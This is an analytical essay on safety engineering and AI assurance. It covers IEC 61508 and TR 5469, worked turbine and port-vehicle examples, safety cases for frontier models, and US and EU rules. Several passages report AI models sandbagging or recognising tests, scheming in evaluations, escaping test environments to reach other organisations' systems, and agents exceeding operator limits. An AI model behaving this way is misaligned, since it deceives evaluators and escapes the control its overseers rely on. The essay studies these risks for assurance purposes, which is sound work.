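| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a turbine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety system | A network decides when to close the steam valve |
| A2 | Works within a safety system but makes no decisions for it | A network checks the speed sensors for faults |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can then make decisions | An AI tool writes the program that closes the valve |
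| B2 | Helps to develop a safety system but cannot shape its decisions | An AI tool sorts the test records |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model's advice changes how often the valve has to close |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model forecasts fuel use from a copy of the plant's data |

At level D, a company can use any class of AI and follow existing standards, and the model may keep learning in service. At every other level, the company has to train the model beforehand and leave it fixed. At these levels, Class II technology needs extra requirements, and Class III has no accepted route.

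This scheme is useful because it makes a company say what would happen if the AI were wrong. The classes are less helpful. A network is in Class II if someone can find good enough methods for it and in Class III if not, so two assessors could easily put the same network in different classes.

TR 5469 contains no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to supply them. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft edition of IEC 61508 covers Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The new IEC 61508 could therefore be published before the specifications it relies on for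 neural networks are complete.

### A turbine with a simple trip

TS 22440 also covers conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Relying on such functions is probably the most practical way to use a neural network in a dangerous plant today.

Suppose a power company runs steam turbines at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). If a generator suddenly loses its load, the turbine speeds up, and at a high enough speed the rotor can burst and throw metal through the casing. The company fits each turbine with a trip, a safety function that closes the steam valve at 3,300 rpm. It also trains a model to predict faults from vibration, temperature and pressure. The model advises staff when to repair a turbine or run it more gently, but cannot operate the trip.

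The ordinary controls let each turbine overspeed about once in five years, and the company tolerates one burst per turbine in 10,000 years. The trip must therefore fail in no more than one in 2,000 overspeeds, which puts it in SIL 3. The engineers build one that fails once in 5,000 overspeeds. They can support this figure because the trip applies one fixed rule to one quantity and its parts have known failure rates.

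The model could make overspeeds more frequent. For example, if it rates a sticking control valve as healthy, staff may keep using the valve. But overspeeds would have to rise from one every five years to more than one every two years to exceed the company's tolerance, because 1/2 × 1/5,000 = 1/10,000. The company therefore only has to show that overspeeds from all causes, including bad advice from the model, stay below one every two years.

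The company can do this with an ordinary trial. If staff follow the model's advice for 20 turbine-years and see four overspeeds, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.46 a year, which is just low enough. A fleet of 30 turbines would complete the trial in eight months. If the model were the only protection against a burst, the company would need 30,000 turbine-years without a burst, by the usual 3/*n* bound, which would take the same fleet 1,000 years.

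The trip makes the requirement on the model 5,000 times looser without making the model any better or easier to understand. As in any trial, the result holds only if later conditions resemble those during the 20 turbine-years.

The model belongs at level C, since its advice can change how often the trip has to act. If an assessor put its network in Class III, TR 5469 would offer no way to approve it. That seems too strict here, because the company can count overspeeds even if no one understands the network.

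### Where the design breaks down

The trip has to be independent of the model, which is harder to achieve than it looks. Separate sensors and wiring help, but a model that predicts faults may still influence how staff maintain the trip. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 2,500 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the trip is out of action for 1/2,500 × 1/2, or 1/5,000, of the time. If the model keeps reporting that the trip is healthy and staff start testing it only every five years, that fraction rises to 1/1,000. Even with no extra overspeeds, the company should then expect a burst every 5,000 years, which is twice the rate it tolerates. The company should not let the model's output change the trip's test schedule.

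The machine must also be able to reach its safe state in time. After losing its full load, a large turbine might gain 300 rpm every second. If the rotor is safe up to 3,600 rpm, the valve has one second to close once the turbine reaches 3,300 rpm. A valve that closes in 0.3 seconds leaves a margin of 0.7 seconds, but a slow valve could let the rotor exceed its safe speed even if the trip is accurate.

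Some systems have no safe state. A turbine can be stopped safely, but shutting down a power grid causes a blackout. If a model balances supply and demand on the grid, engineers need a back-up controller that can run the grid by itself, perhaps less efficiently, and a monitor that hands over control while the situation is still recoverable. The back-up is much more complicated than a valve, so the company has much more to prove about it.

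False trips can also be dangerous. Suppose the turbine powers the cooling pumps of a chemical reactor. If the trip stops the turbine by mistake once a year, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a serious accident, false trips cause one serious accident every 1,000 years on average. That is ten times the rate the company accepts for bursts.

A common remedy is to fit three speed sensors and close the valve only when at least two agree. A single faulty sensor then cannot stop the turbine, whereas one was enough to activate MCAS. The trip still catches nearly every overspeed, because if each sensor independently misses one in 100, at least two will miss the same one only about three times in 10,000. Voting among three similarly trained neural networks would help much less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, data and sensors to reduce these shared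 mistakes.

The biggest limitation of a simple safety function is that it needs a simple sign of danger. Speed is easy to measure, but a cracked blade can break off at normal speed. A vibration alarm might catch some cracks, but if only the model can detect the others, people's safety depends on the model rather than the trip. The same problem affects many uses of AI outside power stations. The forklift can have a bumper that cuts the power, but no cheap sensor reliably recognises a person ten metres away, which is why its makers wanted a neural network.

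Engineers sometimes try to avoid this problem by letting the AI act only within fixed limits. Under TR 5469, this "safety cage" should restrict safe behaviour as little as possible. If the limits are too tight, the AI only duplicates what the limiter does, and the limiter alone would be enough.

### Official advice for plant operators

Governments have begun to recommend parts of this approach. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep humans involved when AI actively controls equipment, to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

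In one of CISA's examples, which is close to the turbine model, a system predicts which equipment needs maintenance but can only read the plant's data. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. This would stop an attacker from using the model to reach the trip, but staff could still act on bad advice.

Human oversight works better when people have time to act. A person has days to question a maintenance recommendation but about a second to stop an overspeeding turbine. CISA acknowledges that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice, and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. So a utility that plans to return to manual control needs staff who still practise it.

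In its voluntary guidance, CISA also acknowledges that AI may not meet the safety standards that such plants require, and that current AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment. But the standards it then lists are three cybersecurity documents from a European telecommunications body, and none of them covers how reliable a turbine trip should be.

### NIST's concept note

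On 7 April 2026 NIST published *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page outline of its planned profile. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and communicate their needs to developers and suppliers. It will address "stringent requirements", including deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and will support rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV).

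This is much closer to safety engineering than the AI RMF is. Sheh and Stanley cite robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers". The turbine trip is one such controller.

Some of the terms need more work, however, such as deterministic behaviour, which means that the same input always produces the same output. This rules out chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but a trained neural network that stays fixed is usually deterministic already. If it misjudges a certain pattern of vibration, it will do so every time, which makes the mistake easier to reproduce and investigate but no less dangerous.

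Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation can also conflict. When a sensor breaks, a model that degrades gracefully keeps running with less information and alerts the operators, while a fail-safe system may stop the turbine. The better response depends on whether stopping is safe, so the profile would need to instruct operators to determine that first.

Sheh and Stanley also want plant monitoring systems to watch for changes that take the environment outside "verified regions of validity", the conditions in which someone has confirmed that the system works. This goes beyond the AI RMF's advice to document a system's knowledge limits, since the system would have to detect when it had reached them.

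Doing that well is difficult. Suppose the turbine model reads 20 sensors and engineers divide each sensor's range into ten bands, which gives 10^20 possible combinations. One reading per second for ten years gives only about 300 million readings, enough to cover at most three combinations in a trillion. Most of the rest will never occur, but a new kind of fault may well produce an untested one while every sensor stays inside its normal range. Engineers can train a second model to spot unusual combinations, but they then need evidence that it works too.

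The concept note does not mention safety cases, integrity levels or certification, so it does not specify how reliable a fail-safe controller must be. A trip that fails one time in ten and a trip that fails one time in 5,000 both fit the description. Under IEC 61508, the company would have to work out how low the failure rate needed to be for its turbine.

NIST plans to reconcile definitions across the fields involved, and "safety" is a good place to start. *Mitigating AI Risk*, Department of Homeland Security guidance for infrastructure operators, uses NIST's definition, which, read literally, makes no allowance for probability. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so a turbine with a small remaining chance of bursting can still be safe. An operator who has to satisfy both a safety engineer and an AI risk manager needs to know which definition applies.

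NIST had apparently not published a draft of the profile or a record of any workshop on it by early December 2026. It has asked the public for examples, sources of confusion and standards that the profile should align with. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) passed this request on to American standards writers. Safety engineers seem to have said little about the note in public, although commenting now is their best chance to get IEC 61508 into the profile. A related NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity drew more than 1,400 comments, so a draft of this one may take a while once people respond.

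OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and calls for resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI against industrial equipment. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, are more concerned with the AI that operators install themselves. They compare this adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cybersecurity problems that they still struggle with. The paper calls for safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

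### Whether a voluntary profile can set safety requirements

IEC 61508 is voluntary too, but it gains force when a regulator, customer or insurer requires it. In the United States, for example, the workplace safety regulator requires plants with very dangerous chemicals to follow good engineering practice, and has accepted a process industry standard on safety shutdown systems as an example of such practice. NIST's profile could gain force in a similar way.

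NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it. The framework now also shapes NIST's more technical advice. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft released in September, follows the structure of the framework's latest version.

Defence contracts went further, using a different NIST document, SP 800-171, which lists specific requirements for protecting sensitive government information. The Department of Defense told contractors to meet these requirements by the end of 2017, but mostly let them assess their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that the contractors it audited did not consistently meet the requirements. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a scheme that requires many contractors to be certified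 by an outside assessor.

This history is encouraging for the profile because it shows that NIST's lack of regulatory power need not matter much. But the process took about a decade, and it worked best where NIST had written requirements that an assessor could check. For example, an assessor can establish whether a contractor uses two-factor login, but would find it much harder to establish whether a turbine "degrades gracefully" unless someone has defined how far its performance may fall and what it must still be able to do.

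Someone also has to check how organizations manage AI risk. OCC (2026), a framework from the federal regulator of national banks, describes how bank examiners should evaluate banks' use of AI, including testing, monitoring and independent challenge. Much of this resembles the AI RMF, but an examiner will ask for evidence. Nuclear plants also have inspectors, but a small waterworks may have nobody qualified to question its AI supplier.

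NIST could make its profile much easier for others to enforce without setting a risk tolerance itself. It could ask each operator to state the usage level of its AI under TR 5469 and, if a safety function guards the AI, the integrity level of that function and who confirmed it. A utility could then require "a SIL 3 trip, confirmed by an independent assessor" in its contract with the turbine supplier, which is much less open to dispute than "fail-safe".

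The usage levels would exempt most AI from a SIL 3 assessment, which could be too costly for a small utility to bear easily. A waterworks that uses a chatbot to draft letters would just record level D, and would need an assessor only if it wanted AI to control chlorine dosing.

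## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A waterworks that uses a chatbot only to draft letters has little to assess, but the model behind it might help someone else attack the waterworks. People can use a general-purpose AI model in many ways its developer did not choose, so the developer cannot describe one machine in one setting, as the turbine's engineers could. Since 2024, researchers and a few developers have tried to write safety cases for such models anyway, mostly about catastrophic harm.

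Most of this work began with two papers, *Safety cases for frontier AI* and one led by Joshua Clymer. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these models, began working on safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that the institute's researchers based their templates on Clymer's work.

Clymer's group described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The inability argument is the simplest, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a case built on it. The developer lists dangerous capabilities as "red lines" and gives evidence that the model does not cross them. This partly avoids the problem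 of open-ended use, because a model that cannot help build a weapon cannot do so for any user.

### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed requiring developers to produce something like a safety case. A regulator would list the main risks from advanced AI and set a threshold for each. Developers would have to show that they keep every risk below its threshold, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The suggested thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democracy or national security, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

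The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. In one test, a developer would receive perhaps 100 models that gave identical answers. Some would follow instructions only when they inferred that someone was watching, and the developer would have to identify these by examining the models' internals. Regulators could also ask for evidence about the company, such as how well it protects its models from theft and whether it has an emergency plan.

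Wasil and colleagues stress that the thresholds are only examples, but a real version would need to fix two problems. First, the thresholds don't specify whether a figure such as 1 in 100,000 applies per model, per company or per year. If it applied to each model and developers released 50 models a year, the total permitted risk would be 1 in 2,000 a year. Second, the thresholds take little account of how severe the harm would be. Loss of control could include human extinction, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

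A developer would also struggle to show that it had met such a threshold. Under the 3/*n* bound, it would need about 300,000 trials, and nobody can run trials of a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states its threshold in words because a number would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. With a numerical threshold, a regulator would at least have to say openly how much risk it accepts. But the developer's estimate would be mostly judgement, and a developer that wants to release its model will tend to judge favourably.

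Wasil and colleagues compare their proposal with the AI RMF on four points.

| Point | Affirmative safety | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Regulators would require it | Companies can ignore it |
| Acceptable risk | The regulator sets a threshold for each risk | NIST sets no threshold |
| Systems covered | Only advanced, high-risk AI | Almost any AI |
| Unacceptable risk | Work should stop, ideally on a regulator's decision | Work should stop, on the company's own decision |

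The comparison leaves out Measure 2.6, under which a company should demonstrate that its system is safe before deploying it. On paper, the AI RMF therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, as affirmative safety does, but in practice the company itself judges whether it has met that burden.

### A capability argument about cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues work through an inability argument about hacking. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

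The developer starts by describing scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It must examine at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks probably cannot help with harder ones. It then chooses tasks to stand in for the real attacks. These are usually "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Finally, it compares the model's results with those of people of known skill.

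Suppose the developer wants to know whether its model could help someone attack a waterworks if that person is a "technical non-expert", who is good with computers but has no security training. The next rank of attacker is a "cybersecurity apprentice". The argument might run as follows, using invented figures.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate arguments about known and new kinds of attack |
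| 2. It creates no unacceptable risk of known kinds of attack | A list of the easiest scenarios, which outside experts have checked |
| 3. It cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a waterworks | Two sets of puzzles, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them |
| 4. Non-experts with the model do worse on the puzzles than apprentices without it | Non-experts solve 18%, apprentices 35% |
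| 5. The tests brought out everything the model can do | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training used, which independent reviewers have read |

Because nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and that a developer would have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot withdraw the model. Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template attaches evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them. They have a point, because evidence that a company would notice a new attack does not show that the risk of one is acceptable.

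Even so, the table is more useful than a list of test scores. A water engineer who had never trained a neural network could point out that none of the puzzles involved the equipment that controls pumps, and other readers could see that this weakens the support for claim 3.

### How the capability argument fails

The developer may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, which researchers call weak elicitation. Suppose the model works alone and solves each puzzle 10% of the time, well below the apprentices' 35%. An attacker can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, the model would solve 41% of the puzzles within five attempts and 65% within ten. Real attempts are not independent, since the model will never solve some puzzles however often it tries, but a score from single attempts could still badly understate what an attacker could achieve.

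Better prompts, software tools and extra training on hacking problems can also raise the score. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep trying such methods until no known method would predictably improve the score much. They also suggest setting a cautious threshold, because a government's hackers may have training data that the evaluators lack. Someone may invent a better method after release, so claim 5 can become false without any change to the model.

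The puzzles may be poor substitutes for a real attack because each has a planted solution, whereas a real waterworks may have no weakness or one that nobody has seen before. Average scores can also understate the risk. If non-experts solve 18% on average but one in 20 of them reaches the apprentices' level, a service with millions of users could bring many people to that level. The template also measures skill but not the number of attacks, a gap that Goemans and colleagues leave for later research. Someone who used a model to attack 1,000 waterworks, with a 1% chance of success at each, would break into ten on average.

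Choosing the easiest scenarios is another weak point, because it is only sound if tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. Models often succeed at tasks that experts find difficult and fail at tasks that beginners find easy.

Finally, a model may behave differently when tested, for example by deliberately underperforming, which is called "sandbagging". Training the model on correct solutions should reveal the hidden ability, but can fail if the solutions are poorly suited to the model. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Wasil and colleagues were already citing an Anthropic employee's account of testing Claude 3 Opus as evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. Feakins and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research used a new training method to reduce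 scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. But OpenAI and Apollo warned that the models' awareness of being tested might explain part of the fall.

The inability argument no longer holds for the cyber capabilities of leading models. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) refers to the "advanced cyber capabilities" of the latest systems and advises developers to expect AI agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A developer of such a model would have to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse, or that the model will refuse to assist with it. Both claims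 are harder to support than inability, because the developer must prove that a dangerous capability will stay under control.

### What developers publish

In a update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. A framework describes the tests and safeguards that a company intends to use as its models become more capable. It covers all of the company's models, whereas a safety case is an argument that one particular model is safe enough.

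During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The developers stopped relying on the inability argument when it lost its support, which is how a safety case ought to work. But they then needed evidence that the safeguards worked, and Bengio and colleagues say it is often uncertain how effective current safeguards are. Skilled attackers who had ten attempts got past them about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have had only about a 7% chance of success, so a developer that tested single attempts could truthfully report that it had blocked about 93% of attacks.

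Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model and its test results. Most do not explain why the results show that the model is safe enough.

Anthropic came closer to a safety case in October 2025 with a report on the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work. The company argued that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. The report was useful practice, but Anthropic had released the model five months earlier, so the report could not inform the decision to release it. In February 2026 Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its safety policy.

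Google DeepMind has committed to reviewing a safety case before it launches a model that reaches certain capability levels. Under OpenAI's framework, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for an internal safety group, which advises the company's leaders. Outsiders can read summaries of much of this work but, as with Waymo and Aurora, usually cannot check the full argument.

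### What outside assessors may see and publish

Some companies have begun to let outsiders check more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

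An assessor with this sort of access could have found the ten-second test result that Boeing left out of its formal submissions to the FAA. The right to publish also matters, because QinetiQ's failure to read the Nimrod reports stayed hidden until after the accident. But a published report is much weaker than a regulator's refusal to approve a product, because assessors apparently cannot stop a release and the developer can end the arrangement. Redactions could also remove details that other experts need to check an assessor's conclusion, though some secrecy is reasonable for reports about how to misuse a model.

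### The Berkeley profile

Assessors need criteria to assess a company against. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides some within the AI RMF's own subcategories. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for developers of the largest models and covers models, including those that a company uses only internally. It also draws on NIST's Generative AI Profile.

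The AI RMF lets a company choose which subcategories to apply, but the Berkeley profile marks some as the minimum. It also makes several of these stricter than they are in the AI RMF.

| Subcategory | AI RMF | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | Understand the intended uses and settings | Also identify foreseeable misuse, such as help with weapons |
| Map 1.5 | Determine and document risk tolerance | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk that reflect society's views as well as the company's |
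| Govern 2.1 | Make roles and responsibilities clear | Take responsibility for a risk if the company has much better information or ability to deal with it than others do |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether to proceed | Check or update all the minimum steps before each major go/no-go decision |
| Manage 2.4 | Keep the means to switch the system off | Also release a model in stages before making its weights downloadable |

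The Berkeley profile corrects a weakness in Manage 1.1. NIST says that work should stop if the risk is unacceptable, but Manage 1.1 itself does not require a company to check its safety results before deciding whether to proceed. A company that follows the profile has to revisit its thresholds before it goes ahead.

Under Map 1.5, Barrett and colleagues also suggest a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. If the developer in the hacking example decides that a score of 35% would be unacceptable, and that better elicitation after release could plausibly add 12 points, it should set its limit at 23%. The non-experts' score of 18% would still pass. Such a margin is sensible, but the developer has to guess how much the score might later improve.

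The profile contains no numerical thresholds, so a company can still choose lenient ones. One of its examples is a policy against building AI agents that could cause physical or psychological harm and have a "substantial chance" of not following people's intentions, if nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. Companies could easily disagree about what counts as substantial. The Berkeley team seems to recognise the limits of voluntary guidance, since its members call for mandatory standards and for regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*.

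### Objections and replies

Safety engineers have complained that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. Many AI developers begin their safety cases after training and argue only that tests found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start earlier and argue separately about development, deployment and what happens after deployment. For biological weapons, a developer could explain what it removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, what further safeguards it added, and who accepted the remaining risk. This would cost little compared with training the model, and it would record decisions the developer has to make anyway.

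A more basic objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so nobody can state the conditions in which it is safe. The best reply is to divide the safety case between the developer and the organization using the model. The developer can address dangers that exist wherever the model is used, such as its ability to help with weapons, while a waterworks that wants the model to control chlorine dosing must argue that this use is safe. The waterworks will need information from the developer, and its argument may no longer hold if the developer changes the model without notice.

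There is also no agreed list of hazards. Clymer's group counted only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it reaches that scale. Counting smaller harms would make a safety case much longer, and the Nimrod review criticised military safety cases for burying catastrophic hazards among trivial ones. A short common list of severe hazards seems a reasonable start, as long as nobody claims it covers every way a model can hurt people.

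If engineers multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and treat extinction as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of extinction gives an infinite risk, and no model could pass. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British test of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. But this test weighs the risk against the cost of reducing it, and almost no cost is too high to prevent extinction. A regulator would probably still have to set a maximum probability of extinction, as Wasil and colleagues propose.

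AI developers have little failure history to learn from. Turbine engineers can use records of how often valves stick, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and an old model's record may not apply to the new one. Reports of incidents and near misses would help if they included how often people had used the model. Four break-outs in 1,000 test runs would be alarming, while four in 10 million might suggest that the other safeguards are working.

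Hostile users make statistical evidence even weaker. A runway finder encounters fog by chance, but an attacker will search for the one prompt in a million that gets past a safeguard and then share it. The 3/*n* bound does not apply when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. Developers can pay experts to attack the model first and can keep several layers of safeguards, but the evidence then depends on how good those experts were. A safety case for a general-purpose model has to cover both safety and security. Industry has traditionally written separate cases for the two, and Feakins and colleagues cite earlier research that found practical difficulties in moving from one to the other.

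A company that writes a safety case profits if people accept it. Goemans and colleagues list this among the reasons to doubt their own template, since evaluators may choose puzzles that the model does badly on. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing a safety case, which he says distorts their thinking. His concern resembles Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, and the remedies for both are looking for defeaters and having outsiders test the main assumptions.

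### Obligations in the EU and American states

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring developers to argue that their models are safe. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

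Every company that follows the safety chapter must examine at least the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. This report is effectively a safety case, because it must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margins the company has left, and in what foreseeable conditions the explanation would stop being true. The company must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

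The AI Office does not approve models before their release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. This gives a developer some reason to make its argument convincing, though less than an offshore operator has, since the operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts its case.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's similar law, due to take effect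 in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state sets a risk threshold or approves models. The ban on false statements could still be valuable, because a safety argument is unreliable if the company can hide its worst test result.

### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal law, but on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. The accord is voluntary and two pages long. Mascellino describes its four layers:

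- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

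Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

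The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and Stan notes that no date has been set for them to finish. The content of the standards matters more than this timing. If a company's standard only commits it to monitoring a model for hacking, an auditor can confirm that the monitor is running without asking how much hacking the company would tolerate.

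Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one because the accord apparently leaves each company to choose and pay its own auditor. Without waiting for Congress, the companies could take a useful next step by publishing their standards, each auditor's conclusions, and any limits on what the auditor could see.

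### NIST's incident practices

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to handling security incidents. Under these practices, developers should limit what an agent can reach, watch for unexpected activity, keep evidence, shut the agent down if necessary, and tell the government and anyone affected. They should also work with independent auditors and evaluators.

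Cybersecurity is a sensible basis for this, since security teams have long experience of responding to intrusions. The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, such as moving money or operating machinery without permission. They also define near misses, and developers could use records of both to gradually build the failure history they lack.

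The definition of a control incident excludes harm that somebody asked for. It covers an agent that breaks out of a test and enters a waterworks' network by itself, but not the same agent attacking the waterworks on a criminal's instructions. Developers will therefore need separate records of misuse to find out whether their safeguards against criminals work.

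## A driverless port vehicle assessed under both approaches

The AI RMF is easier to combine with a safety case for a machine bought to do one job in one place than for a general-purpose model. The company buying the machine can describe its use almost completely, whereas a developer cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The example in this section is a driverless vehicle that carries containers around a closed port. The port, the vehicle and all of their figures are invented.

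The port runs 20 of these vehicles, each for 5,000 hours a year, at up to 20 km/h. The public cannot enter, but crane crews, mechanics and lorry drivers sometimes walk across the vehicle lanes. Each vehicle has a camera with a neural network that detects people and makes the vehicle brake. It also has a laser scanner, which uses no AI and applies the brakes when anything comes within 12 metres of the front. A loaded vehicle needs about 9 metres to stop, so either device should be able to prevent a collision by itself.

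### Matching the AI RMF to assurance documents

The port's safety manager could go through the subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) and, for each one, write the document a safety engineer would expect.

| AI RMF step | Assurance document | What it contains for the port vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Safety management system | Who may stop the fleet, who investigates near misses, how staff report problems |
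| Map 1.5 | Numerical tolerance | At most one failure to stop for a person per million operating hours |
| Map 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 | Operating conditions | Marked lanes, up to 20 km/h, day or night, no public access |
| Map 4.2 and 5.1 | Hazard analysis | The ways a vehicle could hit or trap someone, how likely each is, and what should prevent it |
| Measure 2.6 | Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the vehicle stays within the tolerance |
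| Measure 1.3 | Independent assessment | A report by an outside engineer who can refuse to endorse the safety case |
| Manage 1.1 | Release decision | A signed decision that depends on the safety case and the assessor's report |
| Measure 2.4 | In-service indicators | A count of the people the camera missed, with a limit that stops the fleet |

The AI RMF allows the port to do this but does not require the number, the outside engineer or the link between the safety case and the release decision, so the port has to add them itself.

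The fleet works 100,000 hours a year, so the tolerance allows one failure to stop in ten years. Some of the people in a vehicle's path would jump clear, but a loaded vehicle could easily kill someone who did not. The port's managers should agree the tolerance with the workers and the safety regulator before any testing starts.

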